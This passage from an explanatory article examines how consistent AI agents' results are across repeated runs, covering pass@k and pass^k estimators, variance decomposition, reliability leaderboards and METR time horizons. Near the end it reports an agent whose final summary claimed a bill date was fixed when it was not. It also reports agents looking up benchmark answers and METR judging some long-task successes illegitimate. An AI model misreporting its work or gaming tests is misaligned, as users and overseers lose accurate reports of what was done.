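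All three models are now much less capable than the best ones, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. Variation must also shrink as a score approaches 100%, because runs can then differ on only a few tasks.

### How a small difference grows

The runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. The later divergence at temperature 0 makes little difference in practice, since an agent's full record on a task is far longer. If every token had the same chance of differing, a median of 56 would imply a chance of about 1.2% per token, and two runs would have only a 0.2% chance of still matching after 500 tokens.

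Once two texts diverge, they rarely match again for long, because each new token becomes part of the input for every later one. Gond and colleagues ran the same requests with and without batching, and typically found hundreds of matching tokens before the first difference but almost none between the first and the second. But they compared the texts position by position, so one extra word could make the rest of two similar texts appear not to match.

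Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which the outcome changed too. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a "Paginator" in Django, a popular web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, which was the right one, but put the new code in the wrong place and caused a syntax error. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and fixed the problem.

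In the example, a tiny difference in wording was followed by opposite outcomes, but this doesn't show that the wording caused them. The runs later differed in many other ways, any of which might have mattered more. A tester could check by restarting the agent many times from each of the two openings and comparing the success rates.

Long tasks give small differences more chances to matter. An agent's choice of search affects which files it reads, which affects what it changes, and later steps build on those changes. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, also describe the variation between agents' runs as compounding over time. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability e, and the steps are independent. It then succeeds with probability

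$$p = (1-e)^n$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it succeeds 90% of the time on a 10-step task and 37% of the time on a 100-step task. Two runs would have opposite outcomes 17% of the time on the shorter task and 46% of the time on the longer one. On a 1,000-step task, they would almost always have the same outcome, because both would fail.

Recovering from mistakes makes results more consistent. If the agent notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, the chance of a fatal one falls to 0.1% per step. The success rate on the 100-step task rises to 90%, and two runs are as unlikely to have opposite outcomes as they were on the 10-step task without recovery. In the Django case, running the changed file would have exposed the syntax error. Tests can also bring very different runs to the same result, because there are usually many ways to write code that passes them.

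There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow with the length of a task, but they didn't compare short tasks with long ones. Shorter work does seem fairly stable. *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, ran a test of 1,540 questions six times at temperature 0, and the scores differed by at most 0.84 points. This test was larger than the one in the SWE-bench experiment, which averages out more of the variation, and it was run fewer times, which tends to produce a narrower range. After a rough adjustment for both differences, the range would be about 1.8 points, still below the smallest in the SWE-bench experiment.

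Runs that differ in wording often reach the same answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave three small models school mathematics problems at temperature 0, with and without reusing stored calculations. Between 34% and 47% of the answers changed in wording, but only 1.1% to 2.0% went from right to wrong, and about as many or more went from wrong to right. However, the models gave single answers, with no tools to use and no files to damage.

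### Changing the wording or the harness

Changing the instructions or the harness introduces a different kind of variation, because it can alter the success probability itself. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. That gap is about 19 times the larger of the two standard deviations between runs, so chance can't explain it. Qwen3-32B did worse in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, so nano-agent isn't the better harness for every model. Repeating a test many times in one harness can give a very precise score for that harness, but it doesn't show how the model would perform in the other.

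Changing a prompt without changing its meaning can have similar effects. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes such as different spacing, punctuation or capital letters shifted performance substantially. Computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, differed by six points between the setups with the most and least resources. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits, which reduced the number of timeouts.

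Such changes can also happen without the tester's knowledge. When Verma switched one component of the software running a model, the wording of 55% of its answers changed, compared with under 1% when he reran the same setup. A company could similarly change its customers' results by updating its servers. Buchanan, Linderman and Re warn in *Benchmarks as Software* that test environments also drift after release as the outside software they rely on is updated, so a test may be different a year later.

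To separate the two kinds of variation, a tester has to run each setup several times. The spread among runs of one setup is run-to-run variation. If the averages of two setups differ by a large amount compared with that spread, the difference is an effect of the change. Alternating between the setups, instead of finishing one before starting the other, helps because a busy server or a software update could otherwise look like an effect of the new wording.

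## How is reliability computed from repeated runs?

Testers summarize repeated runs with three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits users who can check results and try again, and pass^k suits unattended work.

### One run, any run, every run

If runs are independent and the success probability is p, then pass@1 is p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is p^k. But a tester never sees p, only c successes in m runs. The usual estimates are

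$$\text{pass@}1=\frac{c}{m},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^{k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The symbol in the denominators is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. So the estimate of pass^k is the share of the possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and the estimate of pass@k is the share with at least one success. The pass@k formula comes from the 2021 OpenAI paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in their 2024 paper on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

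If four of five runs succeed, both runs are successes in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

| k | pass@k | pass^k | 0.8 to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 100% | 40% | 51% |
| 4 | 100% | 20% | 41% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 33% |

The simpler method in the last column overestimates pass^k on average. If p is 0.8 and a tester makes five runs, raising the observed share of successes to the fifth power gives 48% on average, but the true value is 33%. Counting groups gives 33% on average, because that is the chance that all five runs in a group succeed. For one task the count is very crude (when k equals m, it can only be 0% or 100%), but its errors cancel out over many tasks, while the simpler method's bias remains. Counting also requires at least k runs, so five runs can't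 give an estimate of pass^8.

For a whole benchmark, the tester makes these estimates task by task and then averages them. Take an invented benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each:

| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 44 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The system succeeds on 300 of the 500 runs, so its score is 60%. The other estimates are:

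| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 60% | 68% | 72% | 74.4% | 76% |
| pass^k | 60% | 52% | 48% | 45.6% | 44% |

Averaging first and then taking the fifth power would give 7.8%, which is correct only for a system like B in the opening example. Any other system with a 60% average has a higher pass^5, up to the 60% of A and C.

Model rankings can depend on which measure is used. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compares a model that has a 10% chance of solving each question with one that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The second model's average score is five times higher. But if answers can be checked reliably, the first model overtakes it at seven attempts per question, with a pass@7 of 52%, and would eventually solve every question.

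These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If a website goes down for an hour and all five runs of a task fall in that hour, the task will look impossible even if the system could usually complete it. Testers can reduce this risk by spreading the runs of each task over time. They also need to reset the environment after each run so that the next one doesn't start with leftover files.

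### Splitting the variance

Suppose a tester picks one task at random and runs it once. The result is 1 or 0, and its average is p̄, the mean of p over all tasks. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of the squared result is also p̄, so the variance is p̄ − p̄², or p̄(1 − p̄). Subtracting the mean of p² and adding it back splits this into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)\;=\;\underbrace{\overline{p}-\overline{p^2}}_{v}\;+\;\underbrace{\overline{p^2}-\bar p^{\,2}}_{b}$$

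The first part, v, is the within-task variance, the average of p(1 − p) across tasks. It arises because repeated runs of the same task can give different results. The second part, b, is the between-task variance, the variance of p across tasks. It arises because some tasks are harder than others. For scores on a continuous scale, the total variance still splits into within-task and between-task parts, but it no longer equals p̄(1 − p̄).

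The within-task variance, v, equals pass@1 minus pass^2, because the mean of p² is pass^2. Similarly, pass@2 equals pass@1 plus v. In the invented benchmark, pass^2 is 52%, pass@1 is 60% and pass@2 is 68%, so v is 0.08. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which leaves 0.16 for b.

The between-task share of the total is the intraclass correlation:

$$\rho=\frac{b}{b+v}$$

It is also the ordinary correlation between the results of two runs of the same randomly chosen task, which here is 0.16/0.24, or 0.67. The correlation is 0 for B, whose tasks are all equally uncertain, and 1 for A and C, whose results never change between runs.

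A tester can tell A from C by splitting b again, into the variance between family averages and the variance among tasks in the same family. All 0.24 lies between families for A but within families for C, whose families all have the same 60% average. The full split therefore has three parts, which reflect uneven breadth, unevenness within families and unreliability.

The intraclass correlation depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the system. Adding some very easy tasks and some impossible ones raises b, and therefore the correlation, even though the system is no more reliable on the original tasks.

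With one run per task, v and b can't be separated. If a tester draws tasks at random and tries each once, every result has a probability p̄ of being a success, however p̄ divides into reliable and unreliable tasks. Any two systems with a 60% average would produce the same pattern of ones and zeros, apart from chance. Adding tasks gives a better estimate of the total variance but doesn't show how it divides between v and b. Information about the tasks helps a little. If success rates clearly differ between families, as they do for A, or fall with task length, as on METR's suite, those differences must be part of b. They set a minimum for b, but the remaining variance could come from either v or b.

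With K runs of every task, a tester can estimate both parts, but the obvious formulas need correcting. Let p̂ be the observed share of successes on a task. The average of p̂(1 − p̂) is too low, because it measures how far the runs are from their own average instead of from the true p. The variance of p̂ across tasks is too high, because luck spreads the shares out. The corrected estimates are

$$\hat v=\frac{K}{K-1}\,\overline{\hat p(1-\hat p)},\qquad \hat b=\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)-\frac{\hat v}{K}$$

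In the invented benchmark, p̂(1 − p̂) averages 0.064, and multiplying by 5/4 gives 0.08. The observed shares have a variance of 0.176, and subtracting 0.08/5 gives 0.16.

These corrections matter most when K is small, and they are still needed when more tasks are tested. Wang checked this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, treating about 1,000 answers per problem from each model as the truth. He then drew five answers per problem and estimated how much the gap between two models varied from problem to problem. Without the correction, the estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

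### How uncertain is the average?

The two variances also determine how far a benchmark score is likely to be from its long-run value. The average of K runs on a randomly chosen task has a variance of b + v/K, because repeating the task averages out the luck of each run but not the luck of having drawn that task. With N tasks, the tester divides by N and takes the square root to get the standard error:

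$$SE_{\text{new tasks}}=\sqrt{\frac{b}{N}+\frac{v}{NK}},\qquad SE_{\text{same tasks}}=\sqrt{\frac{v}{NK}}$$

The first formula applies when the score is supposed to describe other tasks from the same sampling frame. The second applies when only these particular tasks matter, for example when a company reruns its own test set after a software update. With v = 0.08 and b = 0.16, the standard errors in percentage points are:

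| Plan | Total runs | New tasks | Same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 500 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Four hundred extra runs of the same tasks reduce the first standard error only from 4.9 to 4.2, and no number of reruns could bring it below 4.0. Running 36 additional tasks once each would also reduce it to 4.2. A tester who wants a score that holds for other tasks is therefore usually better off adding tasks. But the tester can't compute the "same tasks" column from a single-run plan, because it requires v, which can only be estimated from repeated runs.

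Reruns make more sense when tasks are expensive to create. If each new task costs C_task and each run costs C_run, the lowest standard error for a given budget comes from about this many runs per task:

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{v}{b}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{task}}}{C_{\text{run}}}}$$

At the prices assumed for the census, an expert's attempt at a task of GDPval's median length costs $234 and a run costs $5. With v/b = 0.5, the formula gives 4.8, so five runs per task would be about right. When many tasks are already available at no added cost, running each task once gives the best estimate of the average, though some tasks need enough reruns to estimate v.

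Wang calls the two parts "prediction noise" and "data noise", and credits Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* with applying the split to language models. Miller also recommended taking several answers per question to reduce the within-task part.

Researchers don't always specify which part of the variance their error bars include. The standard deviations in the SWE-bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues come from rerunning the same 500 tasks, so they are standard errors of the second kind, for a single run. For DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, a standard deviation of 1.5 points gives a v of about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. Its score of 34.4% gives a total variance of 0.226, so roughly half is within tasks. With new tasks, a single run of 500 would have a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 1.5. These figures are rough because they rest on only ten runs. Wang points out that estimating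 v from the spread of whole-benchmark scores wastes information, because it ignores which tasks' results changed. He also criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for reporting only the within-task part, which makes a score look more certain than it is as a measure of general ability.

Both formulas assume that the tester drew the tasks independently. Benchmarks often include several tasks from one family, and a model tends to pass or fail these together, so the standard error for new families can be much larger than the formulas give. In the opening example, A solves either everything in a family or nothing, so its 100 tasks provide no more information about new families than ten tasks would. The standard error is √(0.24/10), or 15.5 points, rather than the 4.9 the formula gives for 100 independent tasks. Miller's paper includes a correction for related questions. Wang leaves it out for simplicity,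 although he says it could matter a great deal.

### Comparing two systems

Reruns are more useful when the goal is to find out which of two systems is better. If both systems try the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so much of the between-task variance cancels out of the difference. What remains is d, the variance across tasks of the gap between the two success probabilities:

$$SE_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}+\frac{v_1+v_2}{NK}}$$

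Suppose two systems both have v = 0.08 and b = 0.16, and have identical success probabilities on every task, so d is 0. If a tester gave each system a different set of 100 tasks and ran each task once, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 6.9 points. Giving both systems the same 100 tasks reduces it to 4.0, and running each of those tasks five times reduces it to 1.8. In this extreme case, repeating a task reduces the standard error as much as adding a new one.

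Wang works through a similar case for HumanEval with typical pairs of models. The table shows how large a difference in scores has to be before it passes the usual test of statistical significance:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate standard errors, one answer per problem | 12 points |
| Separate standard errors, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Problem-by-problem comparison, one answer | 8 points |
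| Problem-by-problem comparison, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

To see how typical this is, Wang compared every pair of models on many benchmarks, using millions of individual results. The within-task part was usually larger. On MATH500, the between-task part of the standard error was typically less than half the within-task part. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the within-task part for two coding models that started from the same checkpoint and were trained differently. For those two models, averaging 36 runs would reduce the standard error of the difference to about a quarter of its single-run size. Wang attributes the small between-task part to the similarity of current models, which are trained on similar data by similar methods, so the same questions are hard for them.

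Temperature changes how the variance divides. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what short programs do, most of the variance was within tasks at a temperature of 0.8 and between tasks at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature made each model more likely to repeat its result on a question, but its score didn't predict performance on new questions any better.

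The standard error of the difference between two models' scores was also predictable. When models of similar ability answer each question once, it is roughly the standard error of one model's score. On a benchmark of 500 tasks where both score about 60%, that is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.3 points could easily be due to chance. The paper's website lists standard errors for each benchmark, so readers can look them up when reading other people's results.

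Wang explains the pattern with a simple model, in which success probabilities follow a Beta(p̄, 1 − p̄) distribution. This is U-shaped, with many tasks near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. It implies that v and b are equal, so the intraclass correlation is one half, which happens to match the rough estimate for DeepSWE. It also gives a formula for pass^k that needs only the average score:

$$\text{pass}^{k}=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\bar p+i}{1+i}$$

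For a 60% score, the formula puts pass^5 at 34%. For DeepSWE's 34.4% it gives 13%, fairly close to the 15.5% that Bjarnason and colleagues report. It is less accurate for the GPT-5 agent on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, where it gives 25% and the earlier estimate was 34%. Both predictions are too low, possibly because stronger models tend to have even fewer tasks with middling success rates than the formula assumes, a pattern Wang also finds. The formula is useful for a first guess when a developer has published only a single-run score, but it can't show whether a particular system is unusually reliable or unreliable, because it gives the same estimate for every system with the same score.

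Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and he leaves open whether the patterns hold for other kinds of scoring. His comparisons also work best for similar models. A pair with very different strengths would have a large d, and reruns would help less than new tasks.

### Outcome consistency

A different approach is to give each system a single score for how repeatable its results are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this score outcome consistency, one of twelve measures in their framework. They run each task five times and score its consistency from 0, for an even split between success and failure, to 1, for the same result every time. The system's score is the average over tasks.

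The preprint's formula didn't work this way. The Princeton group's earlier methodology page gives the consistency of a task as

$$C=1-\frac{s^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\epsilon},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(y_j-\hat p)^2$$

Here y_j is the result of run j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For results of 0 and 1, the sum equals K p̂(1 − p̂). If the runs disagree, p̂(1 − p̂) therefore cancels, apart from the negligible effect of ε, and leaves

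$$C=1-\frac{K}{K-1}=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With five runs, a task with unanimous results gets 1 and a task with mixed results gets −0.25, whether the system succeeded once or four times. The average depends only on K and the share of tasks with unanimous results. According to the page, scores are also clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so each −0.25 becomes 0 and the average equals the share of unanimous tasks, which is 68% in the invented benchmark.

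Four readers independently noticed the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and the final version of the paper replaces the formula with

$$C=(2\hat p-1)^2=1-4\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

Princeton attributes the problem to the K − 1 in the sample variance. But changing K − 1 to K would not have been enough, because it would make the numerator and denominator equal, so every mixed task would score 0. The more important change is to the denominator, which is now 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail result can have. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36, one with three successes scores 0.04, and the invented benchmark scores 0.744.

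The corrected measure is another way of writing the within-task variance. Averaged over tasks, it equals

$$C_{\text{out}}=1-4\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\hat v$$

The factor (K − 1)/K makes a system look more consistent with fewer runs per task. With v = 0.08, the expected score is 0.84 with two runs, 0.744 with five and 0.712 with ten. The Princeton study keeps this factor because its score is meant to describe the observed runs, not estimate long-run behavior. Scores within the study are comparable because it uses five runs throughout, but comparing them with scores from a different number of runs would be misleading. Reporting 1 − 4v̂ would avoid the problem.

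Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". With five runs, a system with a 95% chance of success on every task would score about 0.85, and one with a 60% chance would score 0.23. Both have an intraclass correlation of 0, since neither is more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. The first scores higher because it nearly always succeeds, so its results vary little between runs.

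A system that nearly always fails also gets a high consistency score, because the formula treats success and failure alike. On Princeton's leaderboard, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 66.5% accuracy has 0.69. An agent that failed every task would score 1, the maximum, even if it gave a different wrong answer on each run, because the formula uses only whether an answer was right. Consistent failure has some value, since a user can learn which tasks to avoid. But pass^5 is more useful to someone who needs the work done five times in a row, and it would be zero for an agent that always fails.

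## Has reliability improved as capability has grown?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved, but only slightly. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while their overall reliability score rose much less. That score covers more than whether an agent succeeds again when it repeats a task. Repeated success alone improved much more than the overall score in their data.

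### What the Princeton group measured

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They ran every task five times, at temperature 0 for models that allow it. They note that using temperature 0 may overestimate reliability, because an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

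The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

| Part | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task unchanged | Outcomes became little more consistent; agents chose similar actions on each run but in a different order |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but rewording still hurt some |
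| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was | Average confidence moved closer to actual accuracy, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Only one component of consistency, outcome consistency, concerns whether repeated runs get the same result.

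The preprint covered models released up to January 2026, and the final version added newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that all the new models were noticeably more accurate, but reliability improved only slightly on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the trend may have changed since.

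The group also fixed several faults in its GAIA harness. Agents could find the correct answers in an input file or look them up on websites that host the benchmark, and a missing software component made them fail every task with an Excel file. Such faults can make an agent look more consistent than it is, because it will usually succeed when it can look up the answer and always fail when it can't open the file.

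### Repeated success has improved more than the overall score

Because outcome consistency treats success and failure alike, weak agents start with fairly high scores, which leaves less room for later models to improve. Pass^2 (two successes in two runs) doesn't have this problem. With five runs per task, the formulas in the previous section give

$$\text{pass}^2=\text{accuracy}-\tfrac{5}{16}\,(1-C_{\text{out}})$$

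Applied to five of the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard, this gives:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability score | Outcome consistency | Two successes in two runs | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 10% | 63% |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 18% | 65% |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 36% | 72% |
| 66.5% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 57% | 85% |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 75% | 95% |

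The rows are in order of accuracy, not release date, though newer models are generally more accurate. From the first row to the last, the overall score rises from 0.69 to 0.86, and the chance that an agent fails a task it has just solved drops from 37% to 5%.

Much of this comes from accuracy, since an agent that succeeds more often will repeat its successes more often. The intraclass correlation roughly adjusts for this. It is between about 0.64 and 0.76 for the four most accurate agents and between 0.44 and 0.66 for the other 11, so the best agents are somewhat more consistent than their accuracy alone would explain. But this extra gain probably comes mostly from τ-bench, whose 26 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a June 2026 table of 12 agents, shows no such gain. An agent with 74.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.64, while one with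 20.0% accuracy has 0.72.

Most of the rise in the overall score comes from predictability, which goes from 0.43 in the first row to 0.80 in the last. Consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.84 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.95. The predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so it also tends to rise with accuracy. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeds 80.0% of the time and has a predictability score of 0.81, but it would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% confidence on every task. Its stated confidence scores only 0.54 at telling successes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing, so it is almost no help in deciding which results to check.

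### Longer tasks

Both benchmarks consist mostly of fairly short tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared tasks of different lengths. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks, divided equally among four lengths and three kinds of work. Each model tried each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed attempts. The table shows results for the simpler harness. The last three columns give average partial credit, from 0 to 1:

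| Human time | Average success rate | Software | Web research | Document processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

As tasks got longer, performance fell by half on software tasks but hardly changed on document processing. One reason is that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The three strongest models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still succeeded on about 80% of the longest tasks.

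These are averages over single runs, so they show that longer tasks are harder, but not that repeated runs disagree more. The paper's "variance amplification factor" doesn't show that either. It divides the variance of success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones, but the variance is taken across tasks and depends mainly on the average success rate. Qwen3 32B succeeded 72.7% of the time on the two shorter groups and 48.8% on the two longer ones. If p is the success rate, p(1 − p) is 0.198 for the shorter groups and 0.250 for the longer ones. The ratio is 1.26, the same as the factor the paper reports.

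Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure. They base this on examples such as Qwen3 30B, assuming that the long tasks are about four times as long as the short ones. The overall averages, however, fall more slowly than constant risk would predict. If risk grew in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, a 76.3% success rate at five minutes would imply about 0.15% at two hours, but the models averaged 52.1% on tasks at least that long.

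*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found a much steeper decline. On one agent task, every model fell from near-perfect success to almost none within 16 steps. Khanal and colleagues estimate that the longest tasks in their benchmark need up to about 60 steps, and the best models completed most of them. How quickly success falls depends on what the steps are and whether the agent can recover from a mistake.

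### Reruns of more realistic work

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) present direct evidence that repeated runs give different results on long, specialized work. They gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and provided specialist models that the agents had to learn to operate. They tested 432 setups, running each one five times on each task. The setups differed in the language model, time limit, information provided, and instructions on reasoning and checking.

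In 42% of the combinations of setup and task, the agent submitted an answer on some runs but ran out of time on others. The share ranged from 18% to 72%, depending on the task. This figure is easy to misread, because with five runs, even a setup that finishes 90% of the time has a 41% chance of a mixed record. The agents finished about 81% of all runs, and if every setup had finished at that rate, about 66% of combinations would have had mixed records. Many of the setups were also deliberately poor, with five-minute limits or no guidance on which specialist model to use.

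Among runs that made a genuine attempt, 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same setup and 46% from differences between setups. Scores varied less in higher-scoring setups, which fits the pattern on Princeton's leaderboard.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 real business applications. Most of the tasks take an agent more than 100 steps. The best models fully completed only four of them, so most of the variation is in partial scores. Taking the best of three runs rather than one raised the average score of four models by roughly eight points. If scores on a task follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of eight points implies a standard deviation of nine or ten points between runs.

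Scores on some tasks varied far more between runs. On a human-resources complaint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 out of 1. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. Shi and colleagues reset the applications before each run, so changes left over from earlier runs can't explain the differences.

Both studies show that agents' results still vary a lot from run to run on difficult work, but neither compares successive generations of models, so they don't show whether this variation has decreased.

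### METR's 80% time horizon

People sometimes treat METR's 80% time horizon as a measure of reliability. It is the task length at which METR predicts 80% success, and in Kwa and colleagues' data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page last updated in October 2026, METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant.

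That may sound like no progress on reliability, but it means steady progress on any fixed task. If β is 1 in METR's formula, the success rate on a task of length t is

$$p=\frac{h}{h+t}$$

where h is the 50% horizon. For a one-hour task, success rises from 50% to 80% as the horizon grows from one hour to four, and reaches 92% at 12 hours. Agents remain unreliable at the limit of their ability because the limit keeps moving to longer tasks. High success rates are still a long way off for long work, since 99% success would require a horizon 99 times the length of the task.

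Like the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon measures success across different tasks of similar length, not across repeated runs of one task. An agent with an 80% horizon of two hours might solve the same 80% of two-hour tasks on every run, or it might solve each task on 80% of runs. Its chance of solving a randomly chosen two-hour task five times in a row is 80% in the first case and about 33% in the second.

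METR's published 80% figures also lag behind the latest models. According to Metavert, as of October METR had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 and no 80% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. The latest frontier model in its table was Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The ratio that Kwa and colleagues found would put its 80% horizon at two to three hours, but this estimate is rough, since *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon alone.

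METR's 80% horizon is probably too low. METR (2026) explains that errors in the human times tend to bias 80% horizons downward, and that the horizons are also more sensitive to which tasks are in the suite. If a task that really takes four hours is listed as taking one, for example, failures on it count against the agent's record on short tasks. An 80% horizon of less than half an hour is especially hard to interpret, because Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small gain in ability could move the horizon a long way.

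Other errors make agents look more capable than they are. According to Metavert, METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Success on benchmark tasks may not carry over to ordinary work either. Naam reports that the length of task agents could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

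### Is variation between runs a problem?

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models may vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. But using different methods makes outcomes less consistent only if some of those methods fail. Smaller models may also look consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. A fairer test would compare large and small models only on tasks that both can usually solve.

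Khanal and colleagues make a similar argument about what they call "meltdowns", in which an agent's use of tools becomes disorganized. They detected meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and attribute them to more ambitious strategies. But Kimi K2.5 succeeded just as often on those tasks with meltdowns in only 4% of runs, so a model can reach that success rate without frequent meltdowns.

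Variation can even be useful if someone can check the results and have the agent try again, and Shi and colleagues recommend retries for this reason. How well retries work depends on the check. Suppose an agent keeps trying until a check accepts its answer, and the check accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

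A perfect check accepts only correct answers. If p is 0.6, 88% of accepted answers are correct with a check that also accepts 20% of wrong answers, and 60% are correct with one that accepts everything, the same as with no check.

Agents' own checks are often poor. In one SaaS-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it had dated a bill March 19 instead of March 20 and set out to correct it. It never confirmed the change, and its final summary gave the right date although the bill still had the wrong one. Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling agents to verify their work had little effect. Even the strictest instructions raised the share of runs with a substantive check only from 19% to 22%. A tool that scored answers against the correct solution roughly tripled that share and raised scores on every task, but outside a benchmark nobody has the correct solution in advance. Retries also cost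 more, and they can do damage where actions are hard to undo, for example when an agent repeats a payment that seemed to fail and pays the same bill twice.

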